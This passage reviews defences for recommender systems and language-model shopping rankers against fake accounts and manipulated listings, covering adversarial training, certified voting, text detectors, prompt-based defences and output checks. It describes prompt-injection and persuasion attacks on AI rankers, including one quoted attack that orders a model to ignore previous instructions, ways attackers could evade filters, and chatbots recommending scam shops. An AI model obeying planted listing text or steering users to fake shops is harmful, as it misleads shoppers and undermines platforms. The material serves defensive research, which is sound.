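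Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) is meant to use larger disturbances for users with a low loss, but the formula in the paper does the opposite. Under that formula, a user with half the average loss gets 12% of the maximum disturbance, and a user with twice the average loss gets 73%. This is probably a misprint, but it would mislead anyone who rebuilt the method from the paper without checking the published code.

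Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, adjust the disturbance to the length of the user's vector. A shift of 0.4 barely changes the direction of a vector of length 3 but can reverse one of length 0.3. Their method, PamaCF, sets the size like this:

size = ρ × σ((length of user's vector − average length) ÷ average length)

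The maximum disturbance, ρ, is the same for every user. If ρ is 0.9, a user whose vector is of average length gets a disturbance of 0.45. A user with a vector twice the average length gets 0.66, and one with a vector half the average length gets 0.34.

The paper supports this choice with a proof for a simplified recommender that has only one item, which each user either likes or dislikes. After the same amount of ordinary training, one further round of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one further ordinary round, with or without fake users. The proof requires the disturbance to stay below a limit:

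ε < shorter of (user's vector, average vector) ÷ (learning rate × λ)

Within that limit, larger disturbances improve the bounds on how much the error falls, which is why each user gets the largest disturbance their vector allows.

The proof is weaker support than it first appears. Adding a second loss term makes each training step larger, so part of the advantage after one round may come from faster learning, which ordinary training could match with a higher learning rate. The proof also models a system with only one item, whereas promotion attacks exploit competition between items for places on a list. Zhang and colleagues list the simplified model among their limitations.

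### What happened when fake accounts attacked

Both papers used the classic random and bandwagon attacks and the same two optimised attacks, published in 2020 and 2021. The attack budget was 1%, with five target items. The table shows the targets' average top-50 hit ratio for a matrix-factorisation recommender trained on data from Gowalla, a service where people recorded the places they visited. Without an attack, the hit ratio was zero.

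| Attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.121% | 0.070% |
| Bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.101% | 0.064% |
| Optimised, 2020 | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.103% | 0.079% |
| Optimised, 2021 | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.028% | 0.021% |

PamaCF removed about half of the effect of the two classic attacks and 90% of the effect of the 2021 attack. APR on its own worked well only against the 2021 attack. In the other three rows, its hit ratio is higher than with no defence, though results varied so much between the five runs of each test that these increases could be chance. But on MIND, a collection of news-reading data, APR raised the hit ratio under the random attack from 0.032% to 0.083%, far more than the variation between runs. Both papers nevertheless describe adversarial training as a stable defence against various attacks.

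Even the strongest attack in the table reached few of Gowalla's 29,858 users. It put each target on about 73 people's lists without a defence and about 24 with PamaCF. Attacks on LightGCN, a recommender based on a graph of users and items, were sometimes more effective. On data from the review site Yelp, the 2020 attack reached about 560 of 31,668 users. APR reduced that to about 360 and VAT to about 290, so more than half of the attack's effect remained with either defence.

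VAT's headline figure, an average reduction of 21.53% in attack success, is relative to the best competing defence in each test, so it understates the gain over having no defence. The PamaCF paper gives its corresponding figure as 44.92% in the introduction and 49.92% in the results section. The paper's 11 matrix-factorisation results average about 49%, which suggests that 44.92% is a mistake.

Other defences in the same tests failed against some or all of the attacks. One removes ratings as likely noise when the user's and item's vectors are dissimilar. On Yelp data with LightGCN, it reduced the random attack's hit ratio from 0.381% to 0.058%, better than VAT, but raised the 2020 attack's hit ratio from 1.761% to 5.965%. Another, SharpCF, is a variant of APR introduced in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023). On Yelp data with matrix factorisation, it barely changed the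 success of any of the four attacks.

Detectors trained on examples of the random attack did best against that attack. On MIND, a detector based on a language model allowed a hit ratio of 0.020% for the random attack, slightly better than VAT's 0.026%. Against the bandwagon attack, it allowed 0.083%, while VAT allowed 0.032% and PamaCF 0.016%. Adversarial training has the advantage of needing no examples of fake accounts, which Cheng and colleagues say platforms do not readily have. But without such examples, a platform can check only whether adversarial training has improved its recommendations, not whether it has made them harder to manipulate.

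### Accuracy, cost and attackers who adapt

Adversarial training made these recommenders more accurate on clean data, although it tends to make image-recognition models less accurate on unaltered pictures. On clean Gowalla data, the share of each user's held-out choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations rose from 11.4% to 13.1% with APR, 13.4% with VAT and 13.5% with PamaCF. The gains on Yelp and MIND were smaller. The likely reason is that ordinary training fits some users' histories too closely, and the disturbances discourage this. A platform could therefore have good reason to use adversarial training even if it gave only modest protection.

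Training a model to withstand attack takes moderately more computation than ordinary training. Each round probably takes about twice as long, because the software has to calculate one gradient to find the disturbance and another to update the model. Zhang and colleagues ran most of the defences they compared on one consumer graphics card, and each experiment took several hours. Someone also has to choose ρ and λ. PamaCF worked best with ρ between 0.7 and 0.9, and accuracy gradually fell when λ was too high.

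The more serious doubt concerns adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested VAT against an adaptive version of the 2021 attack. The hit ratio was 0.033%, compared with 0.028% for the ordinary version and 0.201% without a defence. This is encouraging, but the paper's claim that VAT performs better against the adaptive attack is true only of its lead over the next-best defence. The researchers could not adapt the 2020 attack because it depends too closely on the model's loss function. One adapted attack on one dataset is weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail. Neither paper includes attacks that use a second item as a trigger or fake reviews written by a language model.

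### Hardened image networks

Developers can apply adversarial training to either the ranking model or the image network in a recommender that uses product photos. Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), from *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018), applies it to the ranking model. According to *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021), AMR disturbs a photo's features, much as APR disturbs vectors. For the image network, adversarial training means training it on altered pictures.

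The second option would let a platform download a hardened network and leave its recommender unchanged. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) found this approach ineffective. The study tested 54 combinations of defence, attack and recommendation method on three real datasets.

A likely reason is that classifiers and recommenders need different kinds of stability. Adversarial training usually teaches a network to keep giving an altered picture the right label, but a recommender ignores the label and uses the network's features. If alterations to a photo of a sock shift its features slightly, the label can stay correct while the sock's score rises from 2.31 to 2.36, which moves it above any other socks with scores in between.

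Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues compared defences for visual recommenders again in 2021. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), which cites their study, takes a different approach by reconstructing images and detecting altered ones. The aim is to deal with alterations before they reach the ranking, so that the recommender does not have to tolerate them.

### A guarantee from many small models

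Tests can show only that a defence resisted the attacks someone tried. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game, in which researchers design each defence against known attacks and attackers then find a way round it. PORE is their attempt to end the game with a proof. It can use any existing method of recommending from ratings:

1. Draw a random subset of users and take all their ratings.
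2. Train a small recommender on that subset alone.
3. Let it recommend one item to each user in the subset.
4. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
5. Give each user the items that received the most votes.

The method relies on fake users being absent from many of the subsets. Suppose a shop has 100,000 real users and 100 fake ones, and each subset contains 500 users. Each fake user has a chance of about 0.5% of being in a given subset, so the chance that all 100 are absent is:

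(1 − 500 ÷ 100,100)^100 ≈ 0.61

About 61% of the small recommenders are therefore trained without any fake ratings, whatever the attacker does. The table shows how this share changes with the size of the attack and of the subsets.

| Fake users | Subsets of 500 | Subsets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 37% |

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the remaining models all vote exactly as the attacker wishes. Suppose Ben's ten recommended films normally receive 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% and 3% of the votes, and ten other films receive 1% each. After an attack by 100 fake users, each film keeps about 61% of its votes, and the attacker controls the other 39%.

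To leave Ben with only two of his original films, the attacker must lift eight outsiders above his third film, which now has 7.3% of the votes. Dividing the controlled votes among eight films adds about 4.9% to the 0.6% each already had, and the total of 5.5% is too little. To leave Ben with three films, the attacker needs to lift only seven outsiders above his fourth film, which has 6.1%. Each of the seven can reach 6.2%, which is just enough. Ben will therefore keep at least three of his ten films, whatever fake ratings the attacker chooses.

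Jia and colleagues call this number the certified intersection size and calculate it separately for each user. Nobody could train a model on every possible subset, so they estimate the vote shares from a sample and allow for error. With their default settings, the chance that even one user's guarantee is wrong is at most 0.1%. They also adapted an earlier voting guarantee designed for software that assigns a single label to each input. On the largest dataset they tried, the adapted version could not guarantee anything once one fake user joined.

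### What the guarantee costs

The voting did little harm to recommendations when there was no attack. On MovieLens-1M, users went on to rate 27.0% of the films recommended by a standard item-comparison method, compared with 26.3% under PORE. With a different base method, PORE raised the share from 32.4% to 36.3%. These comparisons used subsets of 1,000 users, twice the default size in the tests of the guarantee, but the shares were similar with other subset sizes.

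PORE's main expense is computing, because it trains 100,000 models by default. Each model is small, and a platform can train them in parallel, but the total computation grows in proportion to both the number of models and the size of the subsets. On MovieLens-10M, a dataset with about ten million ratings, the researchers trained only 1,000 models because each took more work to train.

A large platform would have to train more models to get the same number of votes per user, because each model votes only on recommendations for users in its own subset. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, so with subsets of 500, each user is in about 8% of the subsets and gets roughly 8,300 votes from 100,000 models. In a shop with 100,000 users, the same number of models would give each user about 500 votes. The shop would need around 1.7 million models to reach 8,300 votes per user, and would have to retrain them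 whenever it wanted to use new ratings. With fewer votes, the estimates are less certain and the guarantee shrinks.

Smaller subsets would protect against more fake users, but each model would be trained on less data about what people like. A kettle with ten genuine ratings would have none in about 95% of subsets of 500 users. The voting might therefore favour popular products and make it harder for legitimate new ones to appear in recommendations. Films in MovieLens-1M have far more than ten ratings on average, so the tests would not have revealed such a problem.

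### What the guarantee leaves out

PORE guarantees that a certain number of Ben's films will survive an attack, which is useful against general sabotage, but it doesn't limit which items take the other places. In the example, an attacker could promote one film by giving it all the controlled votes. That film would then have about 40% of the vote, compared with 12% for Ben's favourite, and could top his list without breaking the guarantee. Jia and colleagues leave targeted promotion to future work, which would aim to prove an upper limit on the number of genuine users who see the promoted item.

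The calculation also starts from ratings that contain no fake users. A live platform cannot be sure its ratings are free of them, and if they are not, the proof protects recommendations that the fakes helped shape. The platform must also decide how many fake users to plan for. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who registers more than that number, and it falls to zero when fakes make up a large share of all users.

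Some of the proof's assumptions are stricter than a platform needs. It assumes that every fake user can rate the entire catalogue, which would be easy to notice because real people rate only a small part of it. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per fake account could produce a stronger guarantee. A platform could enforce this with rate limits.

The method also fails against edited item text, because leaving out a random group of users removes their ratings but not the product titles. If the small recommenders read titles, a seller who rewrites one changes the input of every model, and the share of untouched models falls from 61% to zero. Altering a photo has the same effect. A comparable guarantee for text would have to leave out pieces of the text itself, as methods that vote over separately retrieved sources do. APR, VAT and PamaCF do not cover this case either,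 because the vectors they disturb come from ratings and clicks, and none of their tests altered listing text.

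## Can filters catch manipulated text before the model acts on it?

A platform can check listings and web pages for manipulated text before its ranking model reads them. It can flag improbable wording, compare the text with known attacks, or ask a second language model whether the text looks manipulated. It can also paraphrase everything outsiders have written, or tell the ranking model to treat that text only as information.

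### Improbable wording

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the filter combines those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. Adding a gibberish token with a probability of 0.0001 raises it to 14.5. In a description of 100 similar tokens, however, the same gibberish token raises the perplexity only to 3.1. Some filters therefore divide the text into windows of ten tokens and use the highest window's perplexity, here 6.4. The platform sets a threshold using honest text and flags any text that scores above it.

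Perplexity filtering suits gibberish, like the string that Kumar and Lakkaraju added to a coffee machine's description, but does badly against readable text. In *GuardAgent*, a perplexity filter caught 2% of manipulated listings on Amazon and 1% on Yelp. It also wrongly flagged 1% of honest listings on both sites, so it did little better than flagging listings at random. Product titles probably make manipulation harder to detect, because a title like "41in Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar Bundle Kit w/Case" is already unusual English, and one more odd spelling hardly stands out.

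Attackers can also make their strings more fluent. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 1,776 strings from StealthRank, an attack that optimises for fluency as well as rank. With a threshold chosen on other data, the filter caught 22% of the strings and wrongly flagged 0.23% of honest descriptions. With a threshold fitted to the test data, it would have caught 23% to 63%, depending on which model produced the strings, and wrongly flagged 1% of honest descriptions. A platform can't fit a threshold to attacks it hasn't seen, so the second result is an optimistic limit.

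### Learning from examples

Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples of honest and manipulated text. Alternatively, they can put the question to a general-purpose language model, with or without examples and written rules in the prompt. GuardAgent combines rules and examples:

1. GPT-3.5 reads an honest text and a manipulated one, and uses a list of rules to pick the manipulated one.
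2. After three wrong choices, GPT-5 compares the pairs, studies the mistaken explanations and revises the rules.
3. To check a new listing, GPT-5 receives the latest rules and the three most similar labelled examples. It answers yes or no and explains why.

The researchers tested GuardAgent on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. They used six attacks on titles. Two inserted typos or punctuation, two replaced words with synonyms or similar words, one added positive words at the end, and one had ChatGPT rewrite the whole title. They kept only edits that successfully promoted the item, and paired each with its original. They used 70% of the data to develop the detectors and 30% to test them, with equal numbers of original and manipulated texts.

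| Detector | Amazon: recall | Amazon: false positive rate | Yelp: recall | Yelp: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model with random examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| Trained classifier (RoBERTa) | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
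| Language model with no examples | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GuardAgent's lead is clearest on Amazon. On Yelp, it caught only slightly more attacks than a language model given similar examples, but it raised fewer false alarms. The results also suggest that asking a capable model whether a title looks suspicious isn't enough, because without examples or rules the model missed most attacks.

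Synonym changes were the hardest to catch, especially on Yelp, where business names vary more than product titles do. Unlike a typo, a well-chosen synonym may leave no visible trace. Some of the test edits were poorly chosen, such as one that turned "Full Size Beginner" into "Full Waist Beginning", which most shoppers would find strange. A seller who picked synonyms by hand might be harder to catch than the edits in these tests.

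The same six attacks appear in both the development and test data, so the main results measure how well GuardAgent recognises new examples of familiar methods. The researchers also tested it on DrunkAgent, the attack on recommender agents' memories, which was not used during development. GuardAgent caught every case, with very few false positives. But the printed example of a DrunkAgent text is much easier to catch than a plausible synonym, because it contains rows of exclamation marks, an order to ignore previous instructions and a demand for the top ranking.

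### One manipulated listing in a thousand

Half the texts in GuardAgent's test were manipulated. The share is probably far smaller on a real shopping site, although nobody knows what it is. Suppose a site has a million listings, 1,000 of them manipulated, and GuardAgent performs as it did on the Amazon data.

| | Manipulated | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 880 | 29,970 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 969,030 |
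| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Of the 30,850 listings the filter flags, 880 are manipulated, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 2.9%, compared with 97% in the balanced test. The filter's error rates are the same in both settings, but precision is lower in the shop because there are 999 honest listings for every manipulated one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of manipulated listings. If 5% were manipulated, the same filter would flag 44,000 of them and 28,500 honest ones, so 61% of its flags would be correct. With Yelp's error rates and one manipulated listing in a thousand, about 6% of flags would be correct, because Yelp's lower false positive rate matters more than its lower recall.

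At the original share, half of the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell from 3% to about 0.09%, or one honest listing in 1,135. Measuring a rate that low takes a very large sample, and GuardAgent's Amazon targets came from only about 1,060 items. The published 3% is also rounded, and the difference between 2.5% and 3.5% is almost 10,000 honest listings in this shop.

A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If the flagged listings went through an independent filter with the same error rates, 774 manipulated and 899 honest ones would remain flagged, a precision of 46%. But two text detectors are unlikely to be independent, because enthusiastic but honest sales copy may trigger both. Evidence from another source, such as a burst of new accounts buying the product, would probably help more than a second text detector.

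### What to do with a flag

A flag from this filter raises the chance that a listing is manipulated from 0.1% to 2.9%, which is a good reason to review the listing but not to remove it.

*GuardAgent* recommends human review for decisions with serious consequences. At two minutes each, reviewing all 30,850 flags would take about 1,030 hours. The platform could start with listings that the recommender shows often, or with those that rose sharply after an edit, because a manipulated listing that nobody sees does little harm. Checking a listing only when its text changes would also save work.

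While a listing waits for review, the platform could keep showing the seller's new wording to shoppers but rank the item using the last version it approved. An honest seller would then lose only the benefit of the latest edit. A new listing has no earlier version, so the platform could rank it on fields such as price, size and verified ratings. If the flag concerns a specific claim, the platform could ask the seller for evidence and leave that claim out of the ranking until the evidence arrives.

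Yu and colleagues' system, also called SCI-Defense, moves flagged items to the bottom of the list and records why. If a shopper sees only the top three of ten products, tenth place is little different from removal. The recorded reason gives the seller something to appeal against, but an appeal doesn't recover sales lost in the meantime.

### Arguments without instructions

A product description can sway a language model through persuasive writing. One attack text in the SCI-Defense tests promotes a car-engine hose by describing a buyer's search, criticising named rivals and explaining why this hose was the best choice. It moved the hose from tenth place to first. The text contains no gibberish and no instructions to the model, so a perplexity filter or a search for instructions would have little to detect.

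SCI-Defense looks for the argument itself. GPT-4o-mini rates each text from 0 to 1 on five techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. The system then calculates:

score = the larger of the weighted average of the five ratings and 0.5 + 0.6 × (highest rating − 0.65)

The second part applies only if the highest rating is at least 0.65. A score of 0.55 or more triggers a flag. Suppose a kettle's listing uses only one technique, criticising its rivals, and is rated 0.8 for it. The weighted average is 0.16, but the second part gives 0.59, so the system flags the listing. A listing rated 0.5 on all five techniques scores 0.5 and passes. In practice, one forceful technique decides the result. Two simpler checks look for improbable strings and for text that seems relevant to everything.

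The main test of SCI-Defense used 1,152 attacks on shopping and web-search queries, half of them step-by-step arguments and half fake reviews. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three. A classifier designed to find harmful content caught fewer than 1% of the attacks, because their wording was not harmful.

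The system caught at least 97% of both kinds of attack on Amazon listings, but only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews on informational web pages, where the attacks sounded less like sales pitches. The main tests all used GPT-4o-mini to write the attacks, rank the items and detect the manipulation, and a model may find its own style of persuasion easier to recognise. A larger model from the same family gave similar detection results, but Yu and colleagues did not try a detector from another company.

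When they applied the same thresholds to other kinds of manipulated Amazon listings, the results varied enormously.

| Change to the listing | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Fake endorsement by an authority | 100% |
| Fake claims of popularity | 100% |
| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| Inflated specifications | 31% |
| Gentle mixture of techniques | 26% |
| Invented citations | 13% |
| Added statistics | 3% |
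| More confident tone | 2% |
| Long list of possible uses | 1% |

SCI-Defense doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a made-up number in a calmly worded sentence usually passes. Most edits of this kind moved rankings much less than the main attacks did. Yu and colleagues recommend adding a check that compares claims with the query and the catalogue.

The row for invented citations also shows why an average measure of detection can mislead. A text with invented citations scored higher than an honest text about 95% of the time, yet only 13% of the texts with invented citations crossed the threshold. Most scored only a little above honest listings, which is too low to be caught by a filter that must flag almost no honest sellers.

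In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem across a wider range of attacks. They tested 15 ways of editing product descriptions and other texts on 729 target items. Some methods used a model's internal parameters to optimise a string, some searched for effective additions by querying the ranker, and others rewrote the text in a fixed style. On average, a language model could distinguish text edited by each effective method from unedited text. But when the researchers set the filter to flag 6% of honest descriptions, the query-based search and several strong rewriting methods kept most of their ranking gains.

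They chose 6% because a simple keyword filter wrongly flagged that share. The filter looks for 24 words and 54 phrases, including "best" and "top choice", so it would wrongly flag the guitar kit in GuardAgent's examples, which comes from a company called Best Choice Products. But it caught different methods than the language model did, so a platform might benefit from using both.

### Rewriting everything

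A language model can paraphrase every description in neutral words before the ranker sees it, without having to detect which ones have been manipulated. The ranker then reads only the paraphrase. This breaks attack strings that depend on exact wording and can remove sales arguments. Truncation, which cuts every description to a fixed length, removes whatever an attacker added at the end, but false facts can survive either method.

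Yu and colleagues compared both methods with their own detector on 240 attacks, 105 of which had promoted an item into the top three.

| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest items pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Truncation to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

On these attacks, the detector gave about the same protection with far less harm to other sellers. It did worse than paraphrasing and truncation on edits it can't recognise. Of 51 successful rewrites that fabricated or inflated something, SCI-Defense blocked ten, while paraphrasing blocked 35 and truncation 30.

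Paraphrasing also removes legitimate advantages. In another test, honest improvements in style, such as clearer language, had put 44 items in the top three. Paraphrasing pushed 30 of them back out, truncation pushed out 25, and SCI-Defense pushed out none. The right defence depends partly on whether a platform wants good writing to affect the ranking. If it wants to rank kettles by their features, losing that effect may not matter much.

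### Separating information from orders

A platform can mark outside text, or place it in a separate part of the prompt, and tell the model to follow only the user's and the platform's instructions. It can also delete sentences addressed to an AI model. A conventional program can enforce a boundary between commands and data, but a language model processes both as tokens, so the separation depends partly on how well the model has been trained to maintain it. Even perfect separation would not stop the model from accepting a false claim as evidence.

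In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on recommendations for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and meeting-transcription software. They wrote 600 requests and collected real candidate products and sources for each. In every trial, they rewrote one seller's source to promote a product that was worse than the best option or failed one of the customer's requirements. Their 22 attack variants included hiding a limitation, making a seller's page look like an independent guide, and adding instructions for an AI model.

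Against eight variants designed to look realistic, they tried five ways of preparing the model:

- A defensive prompt told it to require clear support for important claims and to remain uncertain when sources disagreed.
- Rationale elicitation asked for a short reason and citations for each top recommendation.
- Evidence breakdown made it list the evidence for and against important claims before ranking anything.
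- Context balancing told it to compare all the sources, so that one prominent page did not dominate.
- Instruction filtering told it to disregard any text that tried to direct its behaviour.

The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three. The last row gives the rate when the seller's source used the same format but was accurate.

| Intervention | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
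|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Defensive prompt | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Rationale elicitation | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Evidence breakdown | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Context balancing | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Instruction filtering | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Truthful source, no attack | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

Evidence breakdown helped most, with a reduction of 39.2 percentage points for Qwen. Suppose a customer needs transcription software whose cheapest plan includes single sign-on, which lets staff use their company login. The seller claims on its page that the cheapest plan includes this, but a separate pricing page contradicts the claim. Listing both statements before ranking makes the conflict harder to miss. Asking for a reason after ranking worked much less reliably, perhaps because a model can always cite the seller's false claim as its reason.

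In a closer analysis of Gemma's answers, the target still reached the top three in 58.6% of cases where the model detected the flaw, compared with 92.8% where it missed it. A platform might do better to enforce firm requirements with ordinary software. For example, if its own records show that a product's cheapest plan lacks required single sign-on, it can exclude that product before the language model ranks the options.

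The test favoured evidence checks because the other sources remained truthful. When several planted pages agree, listing the evidence may make the false claim look better supported. Some commercial assistants may, however, do better than these results suggest, because models differed widely in the SearchGEO tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, was the most resistant of the four that Wen and colleagues tested, but it still ranked the flawed product in its top three 72.6% of the time under the realistic attacks, compared with 4.6% when the sources were truthful.

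### Google's rule for AI answers

A search company can also filter web pages before an assistant retrieves them. Google's spam policies count attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the company clarified on 15 May 2026 that the policies cover these responses as well as ordinary search results. Because Google calls this a clarification, the change doesn't by itself show that it introduced a new filter that day.

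Google uses automated systems, and human reviewers where needed, to find violations of its policies. It may lower a violating site's ranking or exclude it from results. The policies prohibit white text on a white background, text with a font size of zero, and unnatural repetition of keywords. They allow hidden text for people using screen readers, and tabs that reveal more content when a visitor clicks.

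The spam policies give no detection rates for manipulated AI answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Google is citing fewer lists in which brands rank themselves first, the format Germain used for his hot-dog page. The fall may have causes other than the policies.

### Attackers who know the filter

Filters for language models generally catch much less when attackers can study them and revise their text to evade detection. None of the four filter studies tested a complete attack of this kind on its main detector.

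SCI-Defense came closest to testing an attacker who adapts to the defence. Its main attack texts were much longer than honest descriptions, with a median of 4,444 characters against 1,240, so a simple length limit caught more than 80% of them. Yu and colleagues then shortened the attacks to an honest length, as a seller who knew about the limit might do, which made the limit useless. The shortened attacks put their target in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51% at full length, and SCI-Defense reduced this only to between 15% and 19%. Yu and colleagues leave a full test, by an attacker who knows the five techniques and the scoring, to future work.

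Such an attacker might not need to change much. A listing whose strongest technique is rated 0.8 scores 0.59 and is flagged. If slightly milder wording lowers that rating to 0.7, the score falls to 0.53 and the listing passes, provided the other ratings are low. Telling sellers which technique caused a flag makes appeals fairer, but it also lets a dishonest seller know which sentence to soften.

GuardAgent was developed without exposure to DrunkAgent, but DrunkAgent was not designed to evade GuardAgent. Wen and colleagues tested every intervention on the same attacked cases, without adapting the attacks to each one. In Nimase and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack revised its text using the ranker's responses, but not the filter's. StealthRank is adaptive in a narrower sense, because it is designed to avoid improbable wording and promotional keywords, which the two simplest filters check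 for.

A detector that uses a language model also reads the attacker's text, so a seller could try to word a listing to make the detector classify it as honest. Nimase and colleagues cite research in which inserted text misled language models that were judging relevance. A realistic test would let the attacker submit a listing, see whether it passes, and revise it repeatedly, much as SIREN revised web pages up to 20 times. The platform could slow this process by limiting how often sellers edit a listing and delaying the result of each check, but this would also inconvenience sellers correcting genuine mistakes.

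## What does checking the output add?

Checking the output gives the platform one more chance to stop a bad recommendation after the system has ranked the items and before the user sees it. The platform can check whether an item is unsafe for this user, whether the answer is true and meets the request, and whether the answer depends on a single source.

### Unsafe for this viewer

The disguised children's videos that drew attention in 2017, often called "Elsagate" after a character in Disney's *Frozen*, led to an early large test of a safety classifier. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) collected 4,797 videos, had three people label each one, and trained a neural network to recognise videos unsuitable for children aged one to five. The network used each video's title, tags, thumbnail and details such as its length and number of likes, but did not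 process the footage.

With four labels, the classifier was right 64% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 89%. They then simulated a small child who searches YouTube, opens one of the top ten results and keeps clicking recommended videos at random. When the searches used Elsagate phrases without their inappropriate words, 3.5% of these walks reached at least one video that the classifier flagged within ten clicks, compared with 1.3% for other children's phrases.

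Those chances are probably underestimates. The researchers inspected all 338 videos flagged during the walks and found about 286 that were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the 176,619 videos the classifier had not flagged, and 1.6% of those, about five, were disturbing. If that sample is representative, the classifier missed roughly 2,800 disturbing videos, so its recall was about 9%. Five videos are a weak basis for an estimate, but even a true rate of 0.5% would mean nearly 900 misses.

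An uploader could also try to fool this classifier. Using the thumbnail alone gave almost the same four-label accuracy as using all the information, and Papadamou and colleagues note that disturbing videos usually have innocent thumbnails. They did not test uploaders who changed their videos to evade the classifier. Their study covered YouTube but not the YouTube Kids app, which offered no way to collect its videos automatically. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) shows examples of disturbing videos that had stayed up for years and were still online in May 2022.

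A more recent audit of TikTok, *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025), found that 83% of the content in the app's mode for under-13s was not made for children, and that some of it was inappropriate. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) used test accounts with different ages and found little difference between what adult and youth accounts were shown, though they call these results preliminary.

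*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) collected 36,971 videos through test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. It compared four language models' labels with those of native speakers on 300 videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the videos were harmful, the model and the speakers would agree on about 71% of all the videos. Checking a tenth of the collection cost about $50, or little more than a cent per video, so accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The model classed 48.6% of the videos shown to an Italian 19-year-old's account as harmful, but that figure is uncertain because the model agreed only moderately with native speakers.

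These TikTok figures can't be compared with the 3.5%, which is the chance per walk on another site, under a different definition of harm. The audits measure what remains after the platform's moderation. They don't show how much its filters removed, or whether anyone had manipulated the feed.

### Real shops and stated requirements

A recommendation for a harmless kettle can still send the shopper to a fake shop. In September 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands and collected 2,265 answers from each service. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026).

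Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 web domains it checked as risky, but only 351 of these were suspected fakes. The other 367 were dead addresses that somebody else could register later. An answer counted as containing a risky site even if it mentioned the site only to warn about it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers containing a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its such answers, and the published percentages imply that the other two services together warned in only about 3% of theirs.

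Podqi has a commercial interest in the result. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that the company sells protection to brands and that one of the brands tested, Madhappy, is its client. Podqi also wrote the questions. Those about regional sites or international delivery produced risky sites 16% of the time, so the overall rate depends on how many of them the test included. Another company, Searchable, tested the same three services in July with more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers with web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or the wrong business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, but ChatGPT did slightly better than Gemini (4% against 5%).

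Podqi's test does not show that manipulation caused the results. A search engine can index a fake shop whose owner never thought about AI assistants, and a language model can produce a wrong address on its own. *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) describes a test by the security company Netcraft in which models supplied 97 domains for 50 brands. Of the 33 domains that did not belong to the brand, five belonged to unrelated companies and the rest were unregistered or inactive. Netcraft identified none as an active phishing site.

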